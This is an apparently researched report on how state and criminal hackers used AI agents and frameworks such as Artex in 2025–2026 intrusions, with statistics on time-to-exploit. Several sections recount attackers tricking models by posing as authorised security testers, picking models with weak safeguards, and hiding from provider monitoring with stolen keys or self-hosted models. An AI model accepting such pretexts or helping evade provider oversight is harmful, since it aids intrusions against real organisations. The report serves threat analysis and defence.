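Taiwan's official figures differ greatly depending on whether they count attempts or incidents. Its National Security Bureau counted about 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day in 2025. Government agencies reported 726 security incidents that year, about 69 percent of them involving unauthorised access, according to Central News Agency's *726 Cybersecurity Incidents Reported by Taiwan Government Agencies in 2025* (2026). That is about 1.3 million attempts for each reported incident. The two counts may not cover exactly the same networks,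 and agencies can't report break-ins they never notice. Even so, a group could double its attempts by running a scanner twice as often without getting into any more networks.

TeamT5's claim is consistent with AI doubling a group's break-ins or leaving them unchanged. Suppose a group makes 1,000 serious attempts a year and succeeds in 2 percent of them, for 20 break-ins. If AI doubles the attempts and the success rate stays the same, the group gets 40 break-ins. If the extra attempts are so poor that the overall rate falls to 1 percent, it still gets 20.

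Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, compared attempts with results in one case, that of a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai whom it considers an opportunist and does not link to a state. On 7 May 2026, the hacker used DeepSeek, running in the Hermes framework, to find and attack vulnerable servers. The model tried one product, dropped it as a dead end and searched for public exploits that might work on more machines. It settled on a product with 25,209 exposed installations in China, sampled about 100 of them and found three running vulnerable versions. It did not break into any of the three, because the exploit needed a web form that anyone could use and their forms required a login.

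The same hacker, working by hand with ordinary tools, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets across both methods, and all 14 confirmed successes came from the manual work. There may have been more, since the hacker deleted one list of targets. Unit 42 thinks the autonomous attacks failed narrowly and would have worked on servers with weaker settings. That is plausible, given what happened in Taiwan two months later, but in this case AI added a lot of activity without producing any known break-ins.

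### Scanning at scale before AI agents

Chinese state hackers could attack huge numbers of machines long before they had AI agents. On 26 August, the US Justice Department announced it had seized the web domains behind QScan and QTRouter, two platforms that a group called QTFY had operated since 2018. QTFY worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included the Chinese army and Ministry of State Security. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms Operated and Used by China State-Sponsored* (2026) lists NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and the Justice Department among the victims.

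QScan searched the internet for vulnerable connected devices and infected them automatically. QTRouter then passed the hackers' traffic through infected devices, so attacks seemed to come from another country or even from the victim's own area. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* (Greig, 2026) reports that QTFY exploited devices in more than 130 countries. Lee describes QScan as industrial-scale reconnaissance built by human engineers.

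| | QScan and QTRouter | The system used in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Known period of use | May 2018 to June 2026 | Four days in July 2026 |
| What it automated | Finding and infecting devices, and hiding where attacks came from | Exploring one government's systems, choosing attacks and checking the results |
| Parts it was built from | The group's own platforms | Free agentic frameworks and an unidentified AI model |
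| Who used it | A Nanjing company serving the Chinese state | Unknown |
| How it came to light | An FBI investigation | An archive that Dream found online |

A scanner like QScan can repeat a procedure on millions of machines, but someone has to write the procedure first. The scanner can't read the documentation of an unfamiliar login service and work out that an account from one system will open another. People used to do that work, but in Taiwan the agents did much of it. Because the agents could decide what to do after each step, it was practical to automate an attack on systems that nobody had prepared for in detail.

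AI did not give the attackers access to more valuable targets than people had already reached, since QTFY's victims were more important than the known victims in Taiwan. Agents also still need a network like QTRouter to send their traffic from.

The saving in labour is hard to estimate. Amir Becker of Dream said that such an operation used to take a sophisticated team, a budget and months of work, while this one took four days. But the four days exclude the time the attackers spent building the system, which Dream says took careful work on how the agents coordinated and made decisions. An attacker who can reuse the system against many governments saves the most labour.

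### What changes without an American provider

Hackers who switch from Claude or ChatGPT to DeepSeek generally escape monitoring by an American company, but someone else may still be monitoring them, depending on how they use the model.

| How the attacker runs the model | Who can read the requests | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|
| Through an American company's service | The American company | The American company |
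| Through a Chinese company's service | The Chinese company | The Chinese company |
| As an open-weight model on the attacker's own machines | Nobody else, unless the attacker exposes the records | Nobody |

The hacker in Zhuhai sent requests to DeepSeek's own service, so DeepSeek could have seen them. Lee argues that this does little to help victims abroad, because Chinese AI companies do not report criminal use of their products. A Chinese spy agency may therefore be comfortable using a Chinese company's service, though DeepSeek has secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude. A Russian or Iranian agency using a Chinese service would be trusting a foreign company, so it has more reason to run the model itself.

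The Zhuhai case also shows that monitoring can help AI companies find and disable hackers' accounts. The hacker tried OpenAI's models through an intermediary, but the models refused requests that broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI then disabled an account it believes belonged to the same campaign, before Unit 42 had shared its findings. Unit 42 mentions no similar action by DeepSeek.

Investigators who can't get records from an AI company have to rely on the evidence they used before AI, such as servers, malicious software, language and choice of targets. That evidence can be enough. The FBI named QTFY's employer and some of its clients even though the group's hackers had worked through infected devices all over the world, but by then the group had been active for eight years.

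Many of the recent cases were discovered because the attackers left files where others could find them. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks on government and financial* (2026) describes 13 servers in Hong Kong on which the security company Hunt.io found stolen source code, exploits and the operators' logs. Another security company, CyCraft, found thousands of screenshots on a public shared drive. The screenshots showed that a start-up of about ten people had sold hacking software to at least four groups for $44,500 to $74,000 and had asked ChatGPT for help decrypting a victim's Signal messages.

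AI agents can cause such leaks. The hacker in Zhuhai told the agent to share files, and it opened the whole home directory to the internet, including passwords, target lists and its own session logs. Agents also produce many written records. An attacker who runs a model privately keeps those records away from an AI company but still has to protect them. Better operators will make fewer such mistakes, so the public cases probably overrepresent careless groups.

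AI may also weaken older kinds of evidence. Investigators often link attacks to one group because the malware is similar. The security company Bitdefender found seven remote-control programs from a group it calls SilkParasite, which spies on Central Asian governments and probably has links to China. The programs used several programming languages and ways of communicating. Two had different code but the same overall design, and Bitdefender suspects that the group had an AI model write the program twice from one specification. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, expects this variety to make attribution much harder, though Bitdefender still connected all seven programs.

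### The price of a weaker model

Open-weight models have recently been about four to ten months behind the best closed ones, but many hackers use models that are even further behind. The hackers in this case chose DeepSeek because it is cheap, fairly capable and has few safeguards against hacking. TeamT5's researchers had not recorded any incident involving Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, and believe it costs hackers too much to run. Cost matters to a small contractor, but China's Ministry of State Security could presumably afford Kimi K3 for targets it considered important.

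An attacker loses little by using a weaker model when the target has guessable passwords and forgotten test features. Suppose a closed model gets into 40 percent of such targets, but the provider bans the attacker after 30 attempts. The attacker gets 12 break-ins. A private model that succeeds half as often needs 60 attempts to match that, and no provider will interrupt them. The closed model looks better if the attacker can easily replace a banned account, and worse if the provider warns the 12 victims, who can then remove the intruder.

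Even Kimi K3 may be too weak at writing exploits to get a spy service into a well-defended target. The service can use its own experts for the hardest steps, or risk using an American model.

Some groups still take that risk. TeamT5 found that one, Slime22, had broken into a Taiwanese technology company and then used Claude Code to move through its systems, posing as an engineer who was testing them. The operators whose servers Hunt.io found used both Claude Code and DeepSeek in a campaign against government bodies in Thailand and Afghanistan and companies in Taiwan. Adding Claude gave them a stronger model, but Anthropic could see the work they gave to it.

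## How quickly criminals caught up with state hackers

Anthropic's first public case of an AI agent doing much of the work of an intrusion involved a criminal. The company published the case on 27 August 2025, eleven weeks before it disclosed the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. The criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002, had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

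The operator gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that presented the work as authorised security testing. Claude then looked for remote-access systems it could get into, collected passwords, moved through the victims' networks and copied their data. GTG-2002 threatened to publish the data, whereas ransomware normally locks a victim's files. Claude helped choose which data to take, read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from about $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic did not say whether anyone paid.

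The criminal case became public first, but the state hackers in GTG-1002 left more of the work to AI and directed their attacks much less closely.

### Who appeared first at each level

Criminals were also first with the simplest use of AI, help with writing. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT came out, the security company Check Point reported that forum users were writing basic malicious programs with it. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI named five state-linked groups that had used language models. Google's *AI risk and resilience* describes Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian groups in early 2025 using models to fix code, research flaws and develop tools, mostly without getting past the safeguards or gaining new abilities.

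State hackers seem to have been the first to use malware that queries a language model while running. After infecting a machine, the malware gets commands or new code from the model, so it can behave differently on each victim's computer. Ukraine's computer emergency team described one such program in July 2025 and linked it to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. That November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that hackers were using AI-enabled malware in active operations. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks* says that both states and criminals used such malware, but the groups it names are APT28 and North Korea's UNC1069. UNC1069 steals cryptocurrency, so it is arguably both a state group and a criminal one.

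The first case of AI-assisted exploit writing was again criminal. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026, describes the first zero-day exploit in hackers' hands that Google believes AI helped develop. The criminals planned to use it on many victims at once to get around two-factor authentication. Google may have prevented the campaign by finding the exploit early, according to Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*.

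By September 2026, criminals were also leaving agents to work largely alone. The main example is an attack that Google investigated and described in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 8 September. A hacker who probably wanted money broke into one organisation's cloud systems and built a framework there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, a set of agent instructions and some prewritten playbooks. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) explains that, without an operator, the agents scanned for other targets, collected credentials, fixed their own technical problems and kept changing internet addresses. They compromised thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations in under six hours.

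*AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) is right to use the word "reach". This hacker used a victim's computers and needed very little equipment or staff to attack many targets. But collecting credentials from careless organisations is not the skill that made the best state hackers special.

Anthropic published similar cases two days after Google. Affiliates of the crime group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 access tokens for Microsoft's cloud from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, and Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work. In another case, the intruders used one stolen developer token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, CyberScoop reports.

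| Use of AI | First criminal case reported | First state case reported | Who appeared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with writing | January 2023 | February 2024 | Criminals, by 13 months |
| Malware that calls a model | November 2025 | July 2025 | States, by about four months |
| Agent-assisted intrusion | August 2025 (GTG-2002) | November 2025 (GTG-1002) | Criminals, by 11 weeks |
| Near-autonomous intrusion | September 2026 | November 2025, if GTG-1002 counts | States, by about ten months |
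| Zero-day exploit written with AI | May 2026 | No confirmed case | Criminals |

The near-autonomous row depends on how strictly one defines "near-autonomous". GTG-1002's operators approved each break-in, so under a strict definition it might count only as agent-assisted. The earliest clear case would then be the intrusion in Taiwan that became public in August 2026. Because nobody has said who was behind that intrusion, states would have no measurable lead at this level.

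Even on the reading that favours states, their longest lead is about ten months, far shorter than the NSA's with EternalBlue.

### Artex

In the autumn of 2026, criminals and state hackers were using the same free tool, an agentic framework for penetration testing called Artex. Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, had published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July or August (accounts differ). The user connects almost any language model and describes a goal in ordinary words. Artex's agents turn the goal into commands, run them, change the ones that fail and use any new passwords they find.

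On 13 November, the FBI warned in an alert about Artex that some intrusions had gone from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that Artex's agents are good at finding systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals, old services and employees' apps. They can also work out which organisations trust each other and attack the weakest one.

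Hackers were misusing Artex by August, within weeks of its release. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints the FBI's alert, mentions attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which criminals took the personal information of about 67,000 people. It also describes a break-in that affected backup customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. The attackers then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of those customers. Microsoft attributed that attack to Chinese state-backed hackers.

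Another Chinese state-aligned group, or possibly the same one under a different name, tried to use Artex to get into software suppliers and from there into other companies. McCarthy and Ramati (2026) call the group Storm-0940 in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*. Such groups could presumably build their own framework, but a free tool saves them the work and makes their attacks look like everyone else's.

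Li took the tool off GitHub on 8 October, saying that criminals had abused it and denying responsibility for their crimes. This did little to stop its use, because other people had made copies and modified versions, and there was a commercial edition called Artex Pro. In early November, the security company Censys found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet. A later count covering June to late November found 8,427, about 90 percent of which first appeared after Li had withdrawn the tool, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). Some of these belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, whose interest probably grew with news of the attacks, but the numbers are still strong evidence that Li couldn't recall the tool.

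Strangers could use Artex almost immediately, unlike the free systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, so ease of use may have mattered more to criminals than how advanced the tool was.

### The attack on the European Commission

The best-known attack linked to Artex, on the European Commission, is also one of the least clear. The Commission, the EU's executive body, noticed the attack on 22 October and confirmed it on 19 November, after Politico had reported it. Martin (2026) reports in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that the attack disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days, including payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation. The Commission caused part of the disruption itself by taking several services offline as a precaution.

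The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the attackers had used AI tools but did not name any. An EU official told Politico that CERT-EU had identified the link to Artex, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). Regnier said that investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff in general and knew of no ransom demand.

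Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) notes that the October attack was the first with an AI tool that the EU had reported. It doesn't help show whether criminals or states are ahead, because nobody has publicly identified the attackers. They made no ransom demand, which might mean they were spies, or criminals whom the Commission interrupted before they could make one.

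### Old weaknesses and noisy attacks

On 24 November, Britain's NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It named Artex as the main framework and also listed Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of these attacks. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper, more persistent and more thorough, but gave attackers no ability that a typical hacker lacked.

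The attacks were also noisy. An agent that tries everything sets off many alarms, though it may succeed before anyone responds. In a second warning on 5 December, the FBI told defenders to look for sudden bursts of traffic and accounts created within seconds of each other. Some attackers had not even removed the word "artex" from the label their software sends to each server. Others had changed it to something reassuring, such as "authorized" or "security-scan" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The NCSC warned that later frameworks may be quieter.

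The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes Artex as one example of a wider shift to largely automated attacks. American agencies now use "super intelligence" as their term for AI, so the title does not mean that the attackers had AI smarter than humans. People still chose the targets and supervised the AI agents.

The size of the rise is unclear because the NCSC published no figures and the FBI gave no count of incidents. As recently as 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. That is compatible with the agencies' accounts if the rise had only just begun. Some of the rise may also come from hackers who would have attacked anyway and now use AI.

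McCarthy and Ramati, who work for the cloud security company Wiz, wrote on 23 November of "explosive growth in successful agentic attacks" in the preceding weeks. Growth in successful attacks is more worrying than growth in attempts. But Wiz sells protection against such attacks. It also belongs to Google, so its findings don't independently confirm those of Google's threat analysts.

### How the capability reached criminals

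Criminals' easiest option was to use open-weight models, so they did not need to train a model or steal one from an AI company. The FBI examined Artex installations that attackers controlled and found mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. The Flash models were cheap, worked well enough and did not refuse requests that mentioned penetration testing.

The timing depended largely on when cheap models became good enough. The start-up XBOW tested a range of models in the summer of 2026. Its head of AI, Albert Ziegler, said that cheaper models were crossing a threshold at which they became worth using, more than they were catching up with the frontier. Six months earlier, an open model would "just get lost" on a long, complicated task, he told Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*. An attacker can now give a cheap model more time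 than an expensive one and sometimes get a better result.

If Ziegler is right, the gap between the best American model and the best open one is a poor guide to what criminals can do. Even if that gap stayed the same or widened, criminals would get a usable hacking tool as soon as the cheap models passed the threshold. XBOW builds its product on such models, but the sudden spread of Artex fits Ziegler's explanation well.

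Criminals who want a better model can buy or steal access to one. Some buy it from illegal resellers, according to the NCSC. Others register accounts in bulk with automated software, according to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*. They can also steal API keys, which let a program use a paid model at the key owner's expense. A lone activist used Claude through stolen keys to attack European political parties.

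Amazon found that several groups with links to China used Artex to steal keys for AI models, then used those keys to run the agents that looked for more. The price of a frontier model hardly matters to these groups, because the victims pay for it until they notice the bill and cancel the key.

Professional security testers built most of the agentic frameworks. Testers and criminals need software that does the same things, and the two uses differ only in whether the system's owner has given permission. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* describes how hackers also used AntiFox, another AI testing tool, to search for credentials and break into accounts on Amazon's cloud. Restricting these tools would hurt honest testers too, especially at small companies that can't afford commercial ones.

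### Whether criminals really kept pace

The dates when cases became public are a biased measure of when criminals and state hackers each started. Criminals attack many victims and often reveal themselves by demanding a ransom, whereas successful spying may never be noticed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that state hackers and criminals start using agents in the same month. States run 5 operations a month, each with a 2 percent chance of becoming public, while criminals run 100, each with a 10 percent chance. A criminal case will almost certainly become public in the first month. The chance that a state case becomes public in any given month is just under 10 percent, so the first would take about ten months on average. The public record would show criminals well ahead even though both groups started at the same time.

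Criminals may therefore not have the lead they seem to have in agent-assisted intrusion and AI-written exploits. Where states appear first, their lead may be longer than recorded. The bias is weaker for GTG-1002 and GTG-2002 because Anthropic detected both by monitoring its own model, without waiting for a victim to notice. However, this monitoring could only detect hackers who used Claude.

Some state hackers are avoiding that kind of monitoring. Google suspects that UNC6508, a group linked to China, broke into other organisations' cloud systems and set up an open-weight model there, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). No AI company would be able to read the group's requests, and the hacked organisations would pay for the computing. Criminals can copy this method, but those who run Artex with its name still visible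 do not seem to be trying very hard to hide.

It is also getting harder to tell state operations from criminal ones. Investigators used to treat a skilful operation as a sign of a state. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable clue, because a lone activist, scattered criminals and a state spy had each run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If a few cases in the timeline were misclassified, some of the gaps between states and criminals would shrink or reverse.

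The claim that criminals have caught up is much more believable for ordinary intrusions, where both sides use similar models and frameworks against similar weaknesses, than for espionage against well-defended targets. The criminals in Google's and Anthropic's September cases finished within hours or days, while the Russian operator in Anthropic's report spent days reconstructing the design of a stolen drone vision system and knew how to use the result. Criminals have little use for most of that work, so they may never try to match it.

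### What criminals have earned

There is little evidence so far that AI has made criminals richer. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimated that ransomware victims paid about $814 million in 2024, down from $1.25 billion in 2023. Payments fell even though criminals already had language models to help them write. Police action against two of the largest ransomware groups and victims' growing refusal to pay probably had more effect than any help from AI.

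Those totals end before GTG-2002 and long before Artex, so they can't show what agents have done to ransomware income. A full-year total for 2026 does not exist yet. Victim numbers are available for some cases, but they measure different things:

| Case | Reported scale | Money reported |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, 2025 | At least 17 organisations | Demands of up to more than $500,000, no payments reported |
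| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Over 2,100 tokens from more than 40 companies | None |
| Google's six-hour case, 2026 | Thousands of credentials | None |
| South Korean financial institutions, 2026 | About 67,000 people's data | None |

A stolen credential is worth nothing until someone uses or sells it. TeamPCP, a criminal group that steals from software developers, either sells what it takes or works with ransomware and extortion groups. Any income from its thefts may reach other criminals months later and would be hard to trace to AI. Stolen data could also lose value if agents produce far more of it than buyers can use. WannaCry showed that a huge number of victims does not guarantee much money.

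Cybercrime could become more profitable and more common before the change shows up in yearly income totals. If agents replace most of the labour in an attack, a criminal group can earn the same amount with fewer people to pay, and attacks on small organisations that were not worth an expert's time may become worthwhile.

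## The shrinking time between disclosure and attack

Criminals and state hackers who use AI agents have mostly attacked weaknesses that were already public, so the time to exploit matters. This is the interval between a flaw's disclosure or fix and the first known attack. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, put the average at 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and at an estimated minus seven days for 2025. A negative average means that, on average, the first known attack came before the disclosure or fix. Most of the fall happened before AI could have contributed much, and part of it results from how researchers calculate the average.

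### How an average falls below zero

Mandiant counts the days from the date of the fix to attackers' first use of the flaw. A flaw that attackers first use ten days after the fix counts as 10, and a zero-day they first use 30 days before the fix counts as −30. The average is negative when the days before fixes add up to more than the days after.

Here are two invented years with five exploited flaws each, chosen so that the means match Mandiant's first and latest figures.

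| | Days from fix to first attack | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier year | −3, 2, 5, 10, 301 | 63 | 5 |
| Later year | −60, 4, 5, 6, 10 | −7 | 5 |

The median is five days in both years. The mean is 70 days lower in the later year because that year had no flaw that attackers ignored for ten months, and because attackers exploited its only zero-day two months before the fix. They exploited the other flaws no faster than in the earlier year.

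Attacks in recent years also look faster than they are, because researchers can't yet count the flaws that attackers are slow to exploit. Suppose the later year had a sixth flaw, which attackers first used 301 days after the fix, and the researchers published before then. Including it would raise the mean from −7 to 44 days. Omitting it therefore turns a positive average into a negative one, which contradicts the argument by StackHawk (2026), a security company, that this bias can only pull an average towards zero.

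### Mandiant's series

The figures up to 2023 come from Pernet's *Threat Actors Are Exploiting Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, and the last two come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

| Period | Average time to exploit | Share of the total fall completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | – |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | 27% |
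| 2021–22 | 32 days | 44% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 83% |
| 2024 | −1 day | 91% |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days | 100% |

More than 90% of the fall in the time between disclosure and attack had happened by 2024, the year before Anthropic published its first case of an AI agent carrying out much of an intrusion.

The time between disclosure and attack has shrunk partly because zero-days make up more of the sample. They were 58 percent of the 60 flaws studied for 2018 and 2019 in *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), and 70 percent of 138 flaws in 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. The Five Eyes agencies saw a similar change. Most of the flaws that attackers used most often in 2023 began as zero-days, compared with less than half in 2022 (Schneier, 2024, *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*).

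Attackers may really be using more zero-days, but CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* points out that companies have also become better at detecting them. Google Cloud reports 90 zero-days for 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 a year seen over the past five years.

The samples also differ in how old a flaw can be. The 2018–19 study included flaws that attackers were first seen using many years after the fix, such as one with a 2010 catalogue number that appeared in a 2019 attack. One flaw used nine years after its fix adds about 55 days to a simple average of 60 flaws. The 2023 sample contained only flaws disclosed that year, so it could not include such a case.

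Attacks on flaws that already had a fix did not clearly speed up between the two studies. In 2018–19, attackers first used 42 percent of the flaws after a fix was available. They used about 29 percent of this group within a week of the fix and 64 percent within a month. In 2023, the figures were 29 percent and 56 percent. The groups had only about 25 and 41 flaws, so the drop from 64 to 56 percent means little. But there is no sign that attackers had become faster in the first month, when many defenders are still installing the fix. Flaws that went unused for more than six months did become rarer, and the 2023 sample had very few of them.

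Attackers could often get an exploit quickly even before this series began. Tenable's *Quantifying the Attacker’s First-Mover Advantage* looked at flaws from three months in late 2017 and found that an exploit was available after a median of 5.5 days.

### Other lists give other answers

CISA keeps a public list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Federal civilian agencies must fix the vulnerabilities on it, and many companies and foreign governments use it too (runZero's *KEVology*). VulnCheck, which sells data on exploits, keeps a much longer list. A campaign site called Zero Day Clock combines the two lists.

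| Who measured it | What they measured | Results |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication | 23.6% in 2024, 29.0% in 2025, 23.4% in the first half of 2026 |
| VulnCheck | Median time from publication to exploitation | 120 days in 2025, 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Rapid7, from CISA's list | Median time from publication to listing | 8.5 days in 2024, 5.0 days in 2025 |
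| Rapid7, from CISA's list | Mean time from publication to listing | 61.0 days in 2024, 28.5 days in 2025 |
| Zero Day Clock | Median time from publication to exploitation | 771 days for flaws from 2018, 68 for 2022, 0 for 2025 |

For 2025 alone, the median time from disclosure to attack is therefore 120 days, five days or zero, depending on the source. VulnCheck's figures, published in *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) and in Garrity (2026), *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, cover every flaw first seen in an attack during the period, however old it is. Of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 55 were more than four years old when attackers were first seen using them. The times in *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026), from Rapid7, another security company, are too short to include many flaws that old, so Rapid7 probably counted mostly recent ones. Rapid7 also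 measured to the date when CISA added a flaw to its list, which may be well after the first attack.

According to its *Independent Reproducibility Guide*, Zero Day Clock groups flaws by the year in their catalogue number. Attackers have therefore had eight years to exploit a flaw from 2018, but only about one to exploit a flaw from 2025. CISA's list also began only in November 2021, so a 2018 flaw on it can seem to have gone unused for three years even if it was attacked earlier. Zero Day Clock fills in some earlier dates from another database, but that can't recover attacks that nobody recorded.

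Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, thinks the steep curve on the site of that name mainly reflects skewed data. A catalogue entry can be published long after the flaw was disclosed, so an ordinary attack on a known flaw can look like a zero-day. The site counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB has 89. Jericho works on VulnDB, a paid competitor, but the criticism of the dates is sound.

The lists also differ in size. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 239 exploited flaws in the company's catalogue and 82 on CISA's list, compared with VulnCheck's 495. A trend in one list may come from a change in what its staff look for. Flaws in content management systems, the software behind many websites, made up a third of VulnCheck's additions in that period, mostly in WordPress plugins.

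VulnCheck's data do contain one sign of faster attacks. VulnCheck recorded 80 flaws in 2025 that attackers first used between one and 31 days after publication, and 75 in the first half of 2026 alone, so the rate nearly doubled. Flaws exploited on or before publication became less common, and the two groups' combined share of the total barely changed, from 38 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026. Attackers therefore seem to have used more flaws just after disclosure and fewer just before it.

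### How a fix reveals the flaw

Attackers can often work out what a flaw is by comparing the program before and after the fix. The lines that changed show roughly where the problem was. If the new version rejects any message longer than 400 bytes, the old one probably mishandled longer messages. With closed software, the comparison takes longer because the attacker has to use machine code instead of readable source code. The attacker still has to write a working exploit, test it on a private copy and find machines that nobody has updated.

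AI models are well suited to this job because they can read the changed lines, suggest what was wrong and try one input after another. Martin reports that, according to Dave Chismon of Britain's NCSC, an exploit either works or doesn't, which gives an automated tool a clear signal of success. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the systems found flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed, and they had the changed lines for most of those flaws.

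How much time AI can save attackers depends on the flaw. Pernet contrasts two from 2023. Attackers could exploit the first, in a WordPress payment plugin, with just a specific line in a web request. Nobody published the technical details for three months, but attacks began within days of a reliable public exploit and peaked at 1.3 million in a day. The second, in Fortinet's remote-access software, drew wide attention immediately, and people posted sample code within two days. The first known attack came four months later. Exploiting that flaw required careful manipulation of memory on machines with several layers of protection, which few attackers can do. An AI model that could do it would save attackers months, but it could save them little time on the payment plugin once the details were out.

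By 2026, the best models could do at least some of this harder work, as their results with known Chrome flaws on ExploitBench showed. Computing costs are unlikely to hold attackers back, since a complete attack on one of AISI's simulated networks typically costs a few hundred dollars or less. But an exploit that works once in a test may fail on real machines with different settings, and the best models have safeguards against this use.

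Cheaper or less careful use of AI produces a lot of useless exploit code. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws catalogued in 2025. AI-written sample code accounted for much of the growth in exploits, and some of it did not work or was misleading. The measured time from disclosure to an "available" exploit could therefore fall sharply even if attackers gained nothing useful. Even working code often goes unused. Of the 2023 flaws with at least one public exploit or sample, 72 percent had no known attacks.

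### Estimating AI's share

Mandiant's average fell by 70 days in total, but by only six between 2024 and 2025. Even if AI caused all of that six-day fall, it would account for only 9 percent of the total. Language models existed in 2023 and may have saved some attackers a little time, but criminals were then using them mainly to write text and basic programs. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year when breaches "were the direct result of AI" (Kutscher 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). A reasonable estimate is that AI caused between none and a tenth of the fall up to 2025, probably near the bottom of that range.

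AI could account for much more of the shortening in 2026. VulnCheck's median time from disclosure to attack fell by a third, and attacks in the month after publication became more common, just as capable models and free agentic frameworks were spreading. But the figures would look the same if criminals had found more WordPress plugins that were easy to attack.

Attackers used AI to write exploits in the GTG-1002 and Grimfengxi cases. Google's May 2026 case involved a zero-day, so it concerns finding new flaws more than reacting quickly to published ones. To show that AI shortened the time between disclosure and attack in a particular case, an investigator would need to know when the fix came out, when the attacker began working on it and how long similar attackers usually take.

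Criminals have also become faster by organising better. In 2022, a group that broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to pass access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. By 2025, the median was 22 seconds, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's malware during the break-in. This interval is different from the time to exploit, but it shows that criminals can make a step of an attack a thousand times faster without AI.

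Records from an AI company or the attacker's own agent would best separate the effect of AI from that of better organisation, because they show how long each step took. Without them, the most useful clue would be which flaws attackers exploit sooner. Better organisation should speed up attacks on all kinds of flaws, because a group can share or sell any exploit once someone has written it. AI should make the biggest difference for flaws that are hard to exploit, like Fortinet's, especially among groups that never had skilled exploit writers.

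Investigators could also compare the exploits' code. It should be similar if many groups bought from one supplier, and different if each group used AI to write its own. This test is becoming less reliable, though, because a single supplier can have a model rewrite the same exploit several times.

### Two British statements

When the NCSC published its annual report on 3 November 2026, British officials pointed to a surge in flaws that software makers were finding and fixing. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, which seems to conflict with the earlier statement.

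The first statement fits the data. Garrity found that the number of catalogued flaws grew by 45 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws grew by 10 percent. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for other flaws. Microsoft's July release covered 622 flaws, two of which attackers had already exploited (Ullrich (2026), in *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*).

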